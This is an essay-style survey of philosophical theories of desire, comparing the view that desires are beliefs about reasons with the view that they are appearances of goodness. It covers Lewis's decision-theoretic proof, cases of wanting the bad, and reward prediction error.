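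If desires are beliefs about reasons, the puzzle has a simple solution. Most philosophers regard akrasia, which is acting against one's own judgement about what one should do, as clearly irrational. Gregory generalises this into the principle that rationality favours an action to the extent that the person believes she has reason to do it. Evita believes that she has most reason to climb, less to tour the brewery and least to drink coffee, so the principle ranks her options correctly.

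The betting example is less damaging to the perceptual view than it looks, because it involves an appearance that the person has good grounds to reject, and defenders of the view already accept that such an appearance has little or no weight. In the important cases, something appears good to Evita and she has no view about whether to trust the appearance. If it is rational for her to act then, Gregory must say that she has tacitly formed a belief, while his opponents can say that the appearance was enough. It is hard to imagine an example that would settle this, because people usually believe what appears to them when they have no reason not to.

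Gregory also objects that desires can be irrational and appearances can't. Suppose you would rather go to a conference by train than by plane, because the train is better for the environment, and would rather go by plane than stay at home. But you would rather stay at home than go by train, because the journey is so long. These preferences form a circle, which seems irrational. If an illusion made line A look longer than line B, B longer than C, and C longer than A, you would not be irrational to see them that way. McCormack answers that a desire may be irrational because it doesn't fit with the rest of a person's psychology, or because it contributes to bad reasoning. He can therefore criticise the circle of preferences as a whole, even if no single desire in it is at fault.

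### The third coffee

Desires often change when people learn something. McCormack gives the example of someone who wants a coffee but stops wanting it when she remembers that it would be her third before noon and realises that it would make her feel sick. A belief that she had reason to drink the coffee would disappear in the same way. But the Müller-Lyer lines still look unequal after we measure them and find that they are equal. Gregory concludes that desires are beliefs and not appearances, because appearances, by their nature, persist whatever we conclude or are told.

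He supports this with two examples. The trailer for *Conan the Barbarian* looked thrilling, but critics and friends had told him the film was terrible, and he didn't much want to see it. The trailer for *The King's Speech* looked extremely dull, but people had told him it was wonderful, and he made sacrifices to see it. In both cases, his desire followed his beliefs about the film rather than how it looked.

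Someone might reply that beliefs can affect appearances too. If you tell a walker that there are snakes about, the vines may start to look like snakes. Gregory answers that telling her there are no snakes might have the same effect, since just mentioning snakes could make her nervous. The coffee drinker, by contrast, lost her desire because of what she learned, and she can explain why it was a reason to stop wanting coffee.

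McCormack first objects that Gregory makes desires too responsive to evidence. The coffee drinker might go on wanting her third cup while fully believing it will make her sick. We expect people to give up a belief as soon as they see strong evidence against it, but few of us would expect them to give up a craving that way. McCormack accepts that the difference is one of degree, since people also hold on to some beliefs despite strong evidence. Gregory could say that beliefs about reasons are especially prone to irrationality, perhaps because they are tied to motivation. But then he would need a separate explanation of how evidence controls motivation, and his theory was supposed to provide that explanation.

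McCormack also explains how an appearance could respond to evidence indirectly. Nobody can want coffee without some idea of what coffee is like, so a desire depends on other states, such as beliefs, perceptions and imaginings. These make up what he calls its representational base. He illustrates how the base can change with someone who has just brushed her teeth:

1. She imagines a cup of coffee as she usually has it, with its flavour, its warmth and its effect on her energy.
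2. She has a capacity to pick out value through feeling, and when she exercises it on what she imagines, the coffee appeals to her.
3. She remembers brushing her teeth and now imagines the coffee mixed with the taste of mint.
4. She exercises the same capacity on this new combination, which disgusts her, and her desire goes.

The evidence changed what she imagined, and the coffee then seemed unappealing to her. She did not infer this from a belief that it would be bad. The same is true of the third coffee if she remembers the first two and so imagines an hour of nausea along with the taste.

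McCormack argues that ordinary perception can also work like this. His example is a eucalypt that has round leaves as a sapling and long ones when mature. Giulia, who does not know this, looks at a forest and sees two kinds of tree. After Valentina explains, she sees young and old trees of a single kind. What she learned has changed how the forest looks to her, and for the better, unlike the walker's nerves. The comparison is weaker because, as McCormack acknowledges, philosophers dispute whether we literally see such things as a tree's species. A sceptic would say that Giulia sees the same shapes as before and has only formed a new belief about them.

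The account also explains why some desires persist despite what we believe. Someone with a strong habit of imagining coffee as delicious may keep imagining it that way even if she believes it will make her nauseous. Or she may imagine the taste of mint and coffee correctly and still not be put off. McCormack suggests that our capacity to pick out value responds very readily to pleasures, as our hearing does to a baby's cry, so desires for food and other bodily pleasures are especially likely to persist despite what we know.

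It is less clear what McCormack should say about *The King's Speech*. If Gregory's friends had told him about a funny scene, he could have imagined it and found it appealing. But if they said only that the film was excellent, he would have learned nothing new about what it contains, and his capacity to pick out value would have no new features to respond to. McCormack might say that Gregory wanted to see an excellent film and came to want this one as a means. Gregory objects to treating desires for means separately, because the perceptual view then cannot explain, for instance, why it is rational to pursue money.

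The belief view has trouble with the opposite reaction, in which the friend with excellent taste may convince someone that a concert is good without making him want to hear it. Gregory must say that this person does want to hear it and is merely unmotivated. People respond to recommendations in both ways, so these cases do not decide between the two theories. They do suggest that Gregory's view is most plausible for desires for means, which people plainly reach by reasoning, and McCormack's for tastes and cravings, which people usually don't reach that way.

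### Lewis's proof

In "Desire as Belief" (1988) and "Desire as Belief II" (1996), David Lewis used decision theory to argue that a simple version of the belief view is inconsistent. He was defending Hume's separation of belief from desire. *Desire-as-belief revisited* (Bradley and List 2008) describes this separation in terms of degrees. Decision theorists use a probability, P, to represent how strongly a person believes a proposition, and a value, V, to represent how much she prefers it to be true.

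Lewis considers the thesis that a rational person desires something exactly as much as she believes it to be good. If A is the proposition that Nora drinks tea tomorrow, the thesis is that V(A) = P(A is good). So if Nora is 50% confident that drinking tea would be good, the value she gives it is 0.5. The argument runs as follows:

1. If the thesis is a requirement of rationality, the equation must still hold after a rational person learns something new.
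2. V(A) is an average over the different ways in which A might be true. When Nora learns that A is true, she rules out only ways in which it might have been false, so V(A) stays the same.
3. When she learns that A is true, her probability that A is good becomes what was previously her probability that A is good given A.
4. By the thesis, V(A) must equal the first of these probabilities before she learns A and the second one afterwards. Since V(A) hasn't changed, P(A is good) = P(A is good given A).
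5. This equality must also hold after she learns anything else. But there are things she could learn that would break it.

Suppose Nora thinks there is a 50% chance that she will drink tea tomorrow and a 50% chance that drinking it would be good, and she sees no connection between the two. A friend who has seen her diary and the leaflet for her medicine tells her only that she will drink tea tomorrow, or that it would be good if she did, or both. This rules out the possibility that she won't drink tea and that it wouldn't be good if she did. The other three possibilities remain equally likely.

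| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| A is true and good | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| A is true and not good | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| A is false and good | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| A is false and not good | 1/4 | 0 |
| P(A is good) | 1/2 | 2/3 |
| P(A is good given A) | 1/2 | 1/2 |

The two probabilities were equal before the friend spoke, and now they are not. Nora's confidence that tea would be good has risen to 2/3, so the thesis requires her to want it more. But the friend ruled out only a way of not drinking tea, so the value of drinking it should not have changed. The same problem arises with any numbers, as long as Nora gives all four possibilities some probability.

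The proof rests on several assumptions. One is that Nora learns by ruling out possibilities without changing the relative probabilities of the rest. Another is that goodness is all or nothing, so one probability can capture how good she expects tea to be. For the second step, Lewis also needs Invariance, the assumption that the value of A doesn't depend on whether A is true or how likely it is.

Richard Bradley and H. Orri Stefánsson reject Invariance in *Desire, expectation, and invariance* (2016). They argue that it is implausible and conflicts with the standard form of the decision theory Lewis used. In that form, anything a person is certain of has a value of zero, so V(A) falls to zero when Nora learns that A is true. This fits the thought that you can't still want what you know you have. But rejecting Invariance does not save the simple thesis, because Bradley and Stefánsson also refute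 every version of it with only two levels of goodness. Campbell goes further in *Against Lewis on 'Desire as Belief'* (2017), arguing that an essential assumption of the proof is false by Lewis's own principles. He notes that most critics accept the proof and try to limit what follows from it.

Broome (1991), in *Desire, belief and expectation*, takes this more common approach, suggesting that a rational person desires a thing to the degree that she expects it to be good. This is consistent with decision theory. The relevant expectation is how good tea would be if Nora drank it, which is 1/2 both before and after her friend speaks, so the problem does not arise. But Broome thinks Hume's followers should accept this principle too. It specifies how strong Nora's desires should be, given her beliefs, and does not imply that her desires are beliefs.

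Alan Hájek and Philip Pettit offer another reply to Lewis in *Desire Beyond Belief*. They suggest that whether something is good may depend partly on the state of mind of the person judging it. "Tea is good" would then resemble "it is raining here", which can express different propositions on different occasions. If Nora's state of mind changes when she learns something, her earlier and later beliefs that tea is good may have different propositions as their objects, and Lewis can't require their probabilities to match. This reply is awkward for a value realist, who will not want the goodness of tea to change whenever Nora learns something about her diary.

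It is also doubtful that Gregory holds the simple thesis. He ties the strength of a desire to the strength of the reason a person believes she has, not to her confidence that she has it. Nora might be certain that she has a very slight reason to drink tea. On Gregory's view she wants it slightly, whereas the thesis that Lewis attacked implies that she wants it as strongly as possible. Gregory still needs to explain what she should want when she is unsure what reasons she has, and Broome's principle is an obvious model.

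The proof doesn't directly affect the perceptual view, because its defenders need not accept Lewis's starting equation. After the friend's odd remark, Nora should be more confident that tea would be good, but tea need not look any better to her. The proof would apply only if the view also required that how strongly a thing appears good to a rational person always equal her confidence that it is good. Defenders of the view have no reason to add this requirement, since they think the two can differ in a rational person.

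### What ought to be

Lauria thinks that all these accounts leave out that desires present things as what ought to be. He has two arguments for this besides the one from direction of fit. In the first, he describes once wanting a paper plane on a whim. His desire seems less mysterious when he adds that he thinks paper planes are beautiful. But if wanting one were just evaluating it favourably, Lauria argues, this explanation would be empty, like saying that it is raining because it is raining. He concludes that people want things because they evaluate them favourably, so wanting must be something beyond the evaluation. A defender of the perceptual view can answer that one evaluation explains another. The plane appears worth having because it looks beautiful, just as a table may look old because its legs look worn.

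In the second argument, Sam stands in front of Niagara Falls and says he wants to see the Falls. His remark is baffling, because people don't normally want what they know they already have. But Sam can still think it is good to see the Falls while he is looking at them. If desires were simply appearances of goodness, it would be hard to explain why his desire ends when he gets what he wanted.

Appealing to what ought to be doesn't obviously do better. People ought to keep their promises even while they are keeping them. In *Defending the motivational theory of desire*, Pineda-Oliva argues that both Lauria's theory and the view that desires are evaluations fail on this point, and he prefers the action-based theory. On that theory, Sam naturally stops wanting to see the Falls because there is nothing left for him to do. Lauria offers a counterexample in which Othello, who believes in time travel,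 has just drunk a gin and tonic and thinks he could go back and bring it about that he drinks that very one. Lauria claims that Othello is still disposed to do so but no longer wants to. It is hard to have confident intuitions about such a case.

Lauria's view makes the most difference to which desires count as mistaken. He describes Mary, who has recently become rich and owns an excellent yacht but badly wants a second, and a man who wants pistachio ice cream every Thursday evening and turns down all invitations for that night. Lauria thinks both desires are caprices, like Kevin's desire to stay in the park, though a second yacht would be splendid and Mary would be right to enjoy it if she had one. He claims only that it is not the case that she ought to have the yacht, not that she ought not to have it. Daydreaming about a second yacht would therefore be less silly than wanting one, because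 a daydream does not present it as something that ought to be.

Mary's mistake may instead be that she wants a second yacht as if it would add a great deal to her life, when it would add a little. Lauria replies that a mild desire for it would still be a small caprice unless she also had a stronger desire for something better. Readers who see nothing wrong with mildly wanting another yacht will not be persuaded, and they can keep the simpler view that her desire is correct as long as the yacht would be good.

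### What would a desire be evidence of?

Suppose an observer knows that Nora wants a cup of tea. If Gregory is right, the observer has learned that Nora believes she has a reason to drink it. This may be useful, because she may know things the observer doesn't. But her desire can't give Nora any new evidence, just as her belief that it is raining gives her no further evidence of rain. If the observer already knows everything she bases her belief on, her desire adds little evidence for the observer either.

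If Nora's desire for tea is an appearance that tea is good, even she may learn something from it that she did not already believe. On this perceptual view, someone who has talked herself into a sensible career but still longs to paint might take the longing seriously. On Gregory's view, the longing shows only that she also believes she has a reason to paint. If McCormack is right, an observer should ask what she imagines when she thinks of painting. If she imagines the studio but never the unsold canvases, her longing does not reflect the life she would actually lead.

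The same caution applies to counting how many people want something. Suppose a hundred people want to see a film because they have all read the same review. If their desires are beliefs, they all rest on one critic's opinion. If they are appearances, each person has a separate reaction, but only to the film as the critic described it. On either theory, an observer can't treat the desires as a hundred independent reports about the film.

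On Scanlon's account, an observer learns from someone's desire which considerations keep coming to that person's mind. This can alert the observer to a reason that nobody had mentioned, but it is a poor measure of the reason's strength. Someone who reads computer advertisements every week will easily think of reasons to buy a computer, and the advertisers chose which reasons he would read about.

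On Mark Schroeder's account, Ronnie's desire to dance is excellent evidence that he has a reason to go to the party, because the desire helps to create the reason. It doesn't show that dancing would be worth doing if nobody wanted to dance. Even on theories that don't make reasons depend on desires, one person may have a reason that another lacks. Katie, as a loyal fan, may have good reason to hope that Ohio State wins, and a fan of the other team may have just as good a reason to hope that it loses. We might learn from their desires what each of them has reason to hope for without learning whether it would be better for Ohio State to win.

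## What about desires for bad or worthless things?

People want to smash plates, humiliate their rivals and smoke one more cigarette. Critics of the perceptual view use such desires to support two objections. The first is that some desires don't present their objects as good, so a desire can't be an appearance of goodness. The second is that even if every desire presents its object as good, the objects are so often bad that we can learn very little about value from what people want.

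The objection that some desires don't involve seeing anything good in their objects needs different evidence from the objection that desires are usually misleading. If the perceptual view covers all desires, one person who wants something that seems in no way good to him is enough to refute it, however unusual he is. But his case would not show that most people's desires mislead them. A smoker who finds the thought of a cigarette delightful is consistent with the view, because the cigarette seems good to him. But if the cigarette is bad for him, and most desires are mistaken in the same way, then desires are poor evidence of what is good.

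### Wanting what one sees as bad

Michael Stocker's essay "Desiring the Bad" (1979) persuaded many philosophers that people can want what they think is bad. In *Two Dogmas of Moral Psychology*, Barry (2009) says that a counterexample to the guise of the good would need someone who wants a thing, thinks it is bad and sees nothing good in it. A smoker who knows the risks is not a counterexample, because he thinks smoking is bad but also sees something good in it. The person in a counterexample need not want the thing because it is bad. Barry calls wanting something because it is bad "perverse desire", and he doesn't assume that it is possible.

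Others think it is possible and even fairly common. In a 1992 essay also called *The Guise of the Good*, David Velleman imagines a man in despair after a profound disappointment. He refuses all invitations, keeps the shades drawn and smashes some crockery. He isn't trying to feel better, which seems to him as absurd as any other project. If he thought smashing things was good for people in despair, he would avoid it.

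The usual reply is that he must see something good about smashing plates. G. E. M. Anscombe took this approach to Milton's Satan, who cries "Evil be thou my Good" in *Paradise Lost*. In *Intention* (1957), she asks what good Satan could see in evil, and suggests that he might condemn goodness as slavish and inglorious, and keep his liberty by choosing evil. Velleman complains that this makes for "a rather sappy Satan", who rejects goodness only for the sake of other good things. Velleman's own Satan wants what he rightly thinks is unworthy of approval.

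Whichever of them is right about Milton, the two Satans would behave differently. If they could keep their liberty without doing evil, evil should lose its appeal for Anscombe's Satan but not for Velleman's. So the reply is testable as long as the defender says in advance what the person finds good, and accepts that the desire should weaken when he can get that in another way. It isn't testable if she may look for the attraction afterwards, because she can always find one. She could say that the man smashing plates likes the noise, or that smashing them suits his mood. Velleman agrees that it makes sense to the man in light of his despair, but denies that this makes it seem good to him. If "good" covers whatever makes sense to someone, the guise of the good is a much weaker claim than it first appeared.

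Barry says that if Satan wanted things simply because they were bad, we might expect him to want a punch in the face. Barry thinks it would be odd to suppose that Satan is that perverse. This helps Anscombe, because if Satan pursues only some evils, something other than their badness must be guiding him, and defiance is an obvious candidate.

Chappell reports a different reply from Oddie, who thinks that Satan can want what he believes is evil but not what he experiences as evil. Oddie says that wanting what one experiences as evil "does teeter on a contradiction", unless it means that Satan is torn between evil and something else. Being torn need not be irrational. Archer, in *Do Desires Provide Reasons?*, compares conflicting desires to a half-submerged stick that looks bent and feels straight.

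This reply works well for Barry's example from Edgar Allan Poe's story "The Imp of the Perverse". A man at the edge of a precipice wants to fall because the fall would be so ghastly. Barry presents him as seeing nothing good in falling. But Poe also mentions "the fierceness of the delight of its horror", so the man seems to feel attraction as well as dread.

Chappell finds Oddie's account of Satan awkward, and thinks it might be more realistic to allow for pure malice, in which someone wants what he experiences as evil. Oddie can't rule this out just by saying that whatever Satan wants must appear good to him, since that is the point in dispute. He needs some sign, other than the desire itself, that a thing appears good to the person who wants it. Delight could be such a sign, but then the man who smashes crockery is a problem for Oddie, because Velleman describes no delight in it.

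### Seeing something good and not wanting it

Chappell also uses Iago, the villain of *Othello*, against the converse claim that anyone who experiences a thing as good desires it. Iago sees goodness in another man and hates him, saying "He hath a daily beauty in his life / That makes me ugly". Chappell takes the man to be Othello. He is actually Cassio, Othello's lieutenant, but the point is the same either way.

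It isn't obvious what Iago should want if Oddie is right. Chappell himself asks why seeing that someone is good should make us desire that person. The relevant desire might be to have the same beauty in one's own life, which an envious man may well want. How he looks next to Cassio seems bad to Iago, and Cassio's death would end the comparison. Iago is therefore a better example of envy than of indifference to goodness.

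In their chapter of Lauria and Deonna's collection, Sabine Döring and Bahadir Eker give a clearer example. Pollyanna, a hopeless optimist, is wrongly sentenced to six years in prison for stealing milk. She manages to see prison as good because she will have plenty of time to read, but it would be strange to conclude that she wants to go there. Oddie could say that she wants the time to read, or that she does want prison very slightly. A more natural response is to drop the claim that every appearance of goodness is a desire and keep the claim that every desire is an appearance of goodness. This makes little difference to someone trying to learn what is good from what people want, because they start from the desires.

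### The parent and the crying child

Gary Watson's essay "Free Agency" (1975) contains an example that is harder to dismiss as literary. An exhausted mother is bathing a baby who won't stop crying, and for a moment she wants to drown the child. In *Desiring the Bad under the Guise of the Good*, Hawkins stresses that the mother doesn't value drowning the baby even at that moment, and that her thoughts disturb her.

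The mother's desire to drown her baby is a serious problem for the view that desires are beliefs about what is good. If she believes that drowning the baby would be good on the whole, she contradicts herself, because she also believes it would be terrible. More plausibly, she believes only that the quiet would be good. Hawkins objects that this replaces the desire to drown the baby with a desire for relief. Some parents may want only relief, but this mother is tempted by the drowning itself.

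Hawkins thinks that drowning the baby seems good to the mother in some way, though the mother never believes that it is good. On the perceptual view, this involves no contradiction, because something can seem good to her without her believing that it is. If the urge disappears as soon as a neighbour offers to take the baby for an hour, she was probably attracted by the prospect of relief.

Alternatively, drowning the baby may not attract her at all. A thought can occur to someone and frighten her without presenting anything as good. In that case it is doubtful that she has a desire, and this would be doubtful on most action-based theories too, unless she is also disposed to drown the baby. The case would be a problem for the perceptual view only if she were strongly disposed to do it and nothing about it appealed to her. She would then resemble Radioman, and the dispute would be about whether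 his disposition is a desire.

### Wanting what seems pointless

Anscombe's *Intention* also contains the best-known example of a pointless desire. Someone says he wants a saucer of mud, but he doesn't want it for anything and can't say what is attractive about it. Anscombe thinks we wouldn't understand him unless he told us, for example, that the mud was a symbol of something or that he loved its rich brown colour. She uses the example to support the guise of the good, but a critic can use it against that view, because a desire can baffle us and still be one that somebody has.

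People sometimes want things that they don't think are worthwhile. Hawkins borrows an example from a children's book about Frances, a young badger who likes her lunch to "come out even". If she needs twelve bites to finish her sandwich, she also eats her pickle in twelve bites and drinks her milk in twelve sips, taking a little of each in turn. Frances couldn't give any reason to think this ritual has worth, but it appeals to her and she enjoys it. The example counts against the view that desires are beliefs about value, and it fits the perceptual view well.

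The man with the mud might be like Frances. If the thought of the mud pleases him, it appears good to him in a small way, even if he can't explain why. If he feels no such pleasure and just finds himself fetching mud, the defender will say that he has an urge and not a desire. This answer is fair only if the defender can tell urges from desires without first asking whether the object appears good. Otherwise she could dismiss any counterexample by calling it an urge.

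### The case that we need not value what we want

Döring and Eker offer a way to draw that distinction without mentioning value. They think a desire disposes people not only to act on it immediately but also to form intentions, fit these into their longer-term plans and adopt policies, such as keeping Sunday mornings free for running. A compulsion doesn't dispose people to plan in this way. Someone who has to check the front door several times may allow ten minutes for it before leaving for work, but he plans around the checking as he would around bad traffic.

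On this account, Radioman may have only a compulsion, which would explain why his behaviour doesn't look like the pursuit of a goal. Döring and Eker add that the guise of the good does not make him less puzzling. If turning on radios seems to him good for its own sake, his behaviour is as bizarre as before, and he also has a bizarre opinion or experience.

Lauria and Deonna answer in their editors' introduction that an odd action can still be justified from the agent's point of view. If turning on radios seems good to a woman, she would arguably be irrational if she saw a radio and left it off for no reason. They also ask whether a policy of turning on radios would be any less puzzling than an urge to do it. It may not be, since someone could presumably plan when to act on a compulsion.

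McCormack's version of the case, in which the dial moves with a pleasantly satisfying smoothness, suggests where the disagreement comes from. We can understand the man's behaviour if we are told that he finds the movement satisfying, but not if we are told only that it seems good to him. Barry similarly observes that people rarely say they want something because it is good. They say, for example, that they want the tuna because it is tasty. Perhaps desires present things as tasty, amusing or restful, and philosophers use "good" as a summary. Barry warns that these descriptions are not equivalent to "good", since an ascetic monk may think that sex is pleasant but deny that it is good in any way. Someone who holds the perceptual view can reply that sex may still appear good to the monk even though he believes it is not.

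Döring and Eker also give everyday examples of people who want things without valuing them:

- During a long business meeting, you remember a joke that would offend several colleagues and isn't even slightly funny. You see nothing good about telling it, but you want to.
- Thomas is reading and wants to go to the kitchen to make coffee. He believes that he needs to go there to get coffee, but he has never considered whether going to the kitchen is good.
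- Pauline, who loves the cinema, wants to see a new French film that critics either adore or detest. She will be glad she went if it is good and will think it a waste of time if it is bad, so she has no view about whether seeing it would be good.

The joke is a problem for the belief view, but mischief can be attractive to people who disapprove of it. Thomas's trip to the kitchen may not appeal to him in itself, but a defender can limit her claim to things people want for their own sake, such as the coffee, and say he wants the trip because of the coffee. Pauline is a harder case. Döring and Eker say that going seems neither good nor bad to her when she thinks about it. But a lottery ticket can look attractive to someone who has no idea whether it will win, and the chance of a masterpiece may attract Pauline in the same way. If she insists that it doesn't, and that she still badly wants to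 go, she is a counterexample.

Their most serious objection concerns desires that last for years. You probably want to live a long and healthy life, and you still want this while you're asleep. Philosophers call this a standing desire, as opposed to an occurrent desire, which is a conscious episode such as suddenly longing to see your nieces. But nothing appears good to someone in a dreamless sleep, so if desires are appearances of value, standing desires aren't desires.

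Defenders of the perceptual view could reply that a person with a standing desire is disposed to have the appearance of value when she thinks about the matter. Döring and Eker object that she may have this disposition for an hour without having the appearance, and would then want something for an hour without valuing it at any point. This is true, but it refutes only the claim that whoever wants a thing must be valuing it at that moment. Daniel Friedrich, another contributor to the collection, holds that standing desires depend on their connection with conscious episodes of desire, and a defender of the perceptual view could say something similar. Most actions would then have only an indirect link to an appearance of value, since, as Döring and Eker point out, people usually act on standing desires without any conscious episode beforehand.

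### Infants and animals

Velleman objects that toddlers want things before they have the concept of goodness. The way children learn the concept supports this objection, because adults teach them what is worth wanting by correcting desires they already have. Dogs want to chase balls but never acquire the concept.

Döring and Eker advise caution with this objection. Many philosophers think that the object of a desire is a proposition, such as that one plays with the ball. If a creature needs concepts to have an attitude towards a proposition, and toddlers and dogs have none, then they can't have desires on this view either. But a toddler may have the concept of a ball long before she has the concept of goodness, so the guise of the good still faces more difficulty than its rivals.

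It is also unclear whether the objection applies to the perceptual view or only to the view that desires are beliefs. Döring and Eker think the perceptual view escapes it, because a thing can seem good to someone who can't form the belief that it is good. Hawkins disagrees because she thinks perceptions involve the same concepts as beliefs. On her account, someone needs the concept of a chocolate bar to see that there is one in the lunchbox. She therefore appeals to simpler capacities, called proto-concepts, and cites evidence from developmental psychologists that children under two have them. She applies the idea to Frances's little sister Gloria, who can hardly speak but wants many things.

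This proposal is testable only if something besides Gloria's wanting the chocolate indicates that she has a proto-concept of goodness. Psychologists might test whether she treats different attractive things as alike, or observe how she reacts when a toy she was eager to have turns out to be dull. Hawkins does accept a limit she could have avoided. She says newborns don't have desires, because they can't yet pick out an object to want, and that what we loosely call their desires are drives and reflexes. That reason doesn't depend on her theory about goodness, so she isn't merely excluding an inconvenient case.

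Archer suggests a simpler reply for those who use the perceptual view to explain how desires give people reasons. They can limit the view to desires that do give reasons, and leave out those of infants and animals. Velleman anticipated this reply and thought it conceded his point. Children pursue what they want before reasons can guide them, so a theory of desire that fits only creatures guided by reasons is incomplete.

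### Goodness as the aim of desire

Some philosophers avoid the problem about concepts by denying that goodness is part of what a desire represents. Someone who believes that it is raining takes this to be true, but her belief is about the weather, and truth is what the belief aims at. Similarly, a toddler's desire for a ball may be only about the ball, and goodness may be what the desire aims at. Sergio Tenenbaum defends a view of this kind in *Appearances of the Good* (2007), on which the good is the formal end of practical reasoning, just as truth is the formal end of inquiry. Amir Saemi also holds that goodness belongs to the aim of desire.

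Velleman accepts that such a view avoids his objection about children, but he denies that desires aim at the good. Someone who daydreams about winning a prize represents it as true that she has won, but she isn't trying to get the facts right, as she is when she adjusts her beliefs to the evidence. If desires aimed at the good, he argues, people would adjust them to signs of value. He thinks people adjust them only to what is attainable. When we come to think something is impossible, we stop wanting it and merely wish for it.

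Velleman supports this by comparing desire with belief. Nobody can believe she is five inches taller than she is, because she would be accepting something she could see was false. But a man in despair can want something he sees is worthless. So, unlike belief, desire does not seem to aim at getting things right.

This argument makes the proposal testable, since we can check whether desires change when people learn about value. Sometimes they do. The woman who realises that a third coffee would make her sick may well stop wanting it, though it is as attainable as ever. The perceptual view doesn't need desires to be as responsive as beliefs. Eyesight is for seeing how things are, even though a stick in water still looks bent to people who know it is straight. It would be enough if our capacity for desire generally picked out what is good, even if a few desires were perverse.

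Tenenbaum's thesis is harder to test if it only sets a standard for desires. Satan would not refute it, because he might be failing to meet the standard. But a standard at least allows desires to be mistaken. Friedrich also moves goodness out of what a desire represents, but he denies that desires can be correct or incorrect. He compares desiring with giving an order, which differs from asserting something in force, not in content. To want coffee, he thinks, is to represent drinking it with a similar force, which people experience as a feeling of need. Someone who wants flowers on her grave, he says, has not fallen short of any standard, even if the flowers do her no good. So anyone who hopes to treat desires as accurate or inaccurate can't adopt his solution as it stands.

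### Claiming less about desire

Chappell suggests that Oddie could claim only that wanting a thing is typically experiencing it as good. Oddie could then accept that Satan wants what he experiences as evil. Chappell also mentions a version of the claim limited to rational desires.

In principle, we could easily test the version with "typically" by finding out how many desires come with an appearance of goodness. A few villains would not refute it. But it is no longer an account of what a desire is. Smoke typically comes from fire, but that doesn't make it a kind of fire. Someone interested in desires as evidence may not mind, because smoke is still evidence of fire, but she will have to check whether a particular desire is typical before she relies on it.

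The version with "rational" depends on what makes a desire rational. If a desire is rational only when its object appears good, the claim is true by definition. The claim is more interesting if we judge rationality by something else, such as whether a desire fits with the person's other desires and would survive learning the facts. But a cruel man's desires might pass both tests even though their objects appear in no way good to him, in which case this version would also be false.

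### Why one illusion doesn't discredit sight

Even if the perceptual view survives these cases, perhaps in a weakened form, desires may be wrong so often that they tell us little about what is good. A list of bad desires doesn't establish this, just as a list of optical illusions doesn't establish that we should stop trusting our eyes. We usually discover an illusion by looking again or by measuring, which also relies on sight. And we can often predict when our eyes will mislead us. For example, we know that a straight oar will look bent in water.

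Errors therefore discredit a source of evidence if they are both frequent and impossible to recognise, but not if people can recognise them or they are very rare. If half of all green tomatoes looked red in every light, and touching or tasting them gave no clue, a tomato's looking red would be much weaker evidence that it was red. If only one tomato in a million misled us in this way, we could go on judging tomatoes by their colour.

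People can often tell when a desire is likely to mislead them, just as they can tell that strange lighting may mislead them about the colour of Chappell's rose. They know not to shop for food when they are hungry or answer an insulting letter at midnight. But a desire is harder to check than a colour, because no instrument measures value. People have to rely on whether they enjoy what they get, whether they still want it the next day and what others think of it. These checks are partly independent of the original desire, but they may all fail together if the same upbringing has shaped what a person wants, what she enjoys and whom she listens to.

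How often desires are wrong also depends on how much they present about their objects, as it did with Nora's tasty tea. If each desire presents its object as good in just one respect, very few are mistaken. But then we can learn little from a desire about whether its object is good on the whole, which is usually what we want to know. Saying that Satan and the smoker see something good in some respect is the most helpful reply to those cases, but it makes desires less useful as evidence.

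### Where incorrect desires come from

Whether people can recognise their mistakes depends largely on what causes them. A single desire may have several causes, as when someone starts smoking because of an advertisement and continues out of habit, but it is still useful to consider the main causes separately.

Appetite's influence is probably the easiest to detect. Hunger makes a fourth helping look better than it is, and exhaustion makes many things look better than another minute of a baby's crying. These states come and go, and people can remember how different things looked before lunch or after a night's sleep. They can often feel the state as well, so they know when to trust a desire less, even if the desire doesn't weaken.

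Habit is less noticeable because it has no distinctive feeling. A man may want to watch the evening news for years after it has stopped informing or entertaining him. He can discover this by paying attention while he watches, or by going without it for two weeks and seeing whether he misses it. In addiction, craving can persist even when people know the drug is harming them.

People can't detect a false belief just by examining the desire that rests on it. If Nora wrongly thinks that tea is safe with her medicine, her desire for tea will feel the same as it would if she were right. She can discover the mistake by rereading the leaflet or asking a pharmacist. On the perceptual view, she was right about the value of what she imagined, because a harmless cup of tea would have been good.

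Malice is different because the malicious person often has the facts he needs. Someone who hopes that a colleague's lecture will go badly usually knows that he is jealous, and he would be embarrassed to tell anyone why he is looking forward to it. He could detect his mistake by asking whether the failure would still look attractive if it happened to a stranger. But his anger or envy also gives him a motive not to detect it. He may persuade himself that the colleague deserves to be humbled, and come to see his desire as a concern for justice.

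Manipulation is the most troubling cause, because a skilful manipulator tries to produce desires that seem to be the person's own. Nora's craving for tea would feel the same whether a hypnotist planted it or she was thirsty. She could discover its origin only by learning about her past, and the hypnotist may have prevented her from doing so. Hardship can have a similar effect without anyone intending it, if people stop wanting what they have no hope of getting. An outsider may notice either influence more easily, for instance by comparing people who saw an advertisement with similar people who didn't. If only those who saw it want the product, there is reason to doubt that they are responding to the product's value, though the advertisement may simply have told them about something good.

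## What do experiments on wanting show?

Psychologists and neuroscientists can test whether people and animals want what they enjoy, whether they want what their bodies need, and whether their wants improve with experience. No experiment can measure whether a cup of tea is good for Nora on the whole, but if wants had no connection with enjoyment, bodily need or experience, it would be hard to believe that we can learn about value from them. The most detailed evidence comes from rats, because experimenters can change a rat's brain or its bodily needs and see what it then wants.

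### Learning from surprise

Much of this research relies on the idea of reward prediction error, the difference between the reward someone gets and the reward she expected. Lauria and Deonna describe the usual picture in neuroscience, on which someone who wants a banana anticipates a reward, and her brain compares this with what she gets.

Suppose Nora tries a new café and expects its tea to give her 4 units of reward. The tea is stale and gives her only 1, so the prediction error is 1 − 4 = −3. How far this changes her expectation depends on her learning rate, a number between 0 and 1. If it is 0.5, her new expectation is:

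4 + 0.5 × (1 − 4) = 2.5

If the next two cups are equally stale, her expectation falls to 1.75 and then to about 1.4. If she wants the tea in proportion to the reward she expects, her desire now matches the tea's actual reward more closely than before.

This kind of learning has two weaknesses. It corrects only her expectations about reward, so if the café's tea is delicious but interferes with her medicine without her noticing, she will go on wanting it. It also works only while she keeps trying the tea, so it tends to correct wanting something too much but may not correct wanting it too little. If she gives up on the café after three cups, she won't find out that it has changed its supplier.

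Neuroscientists connect prediction error with dopamine, a chemical some brain cells use to signal to others. In a chapter of Lauria and Deonna's collection, Timothy Schroeder explains that the brain's reward system releases more dopamine than usual when a reward is better than expected, and less when it is worse. The expectation can be unconscious, more like something a person has come to take for granted.

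### Desire as what drives learning

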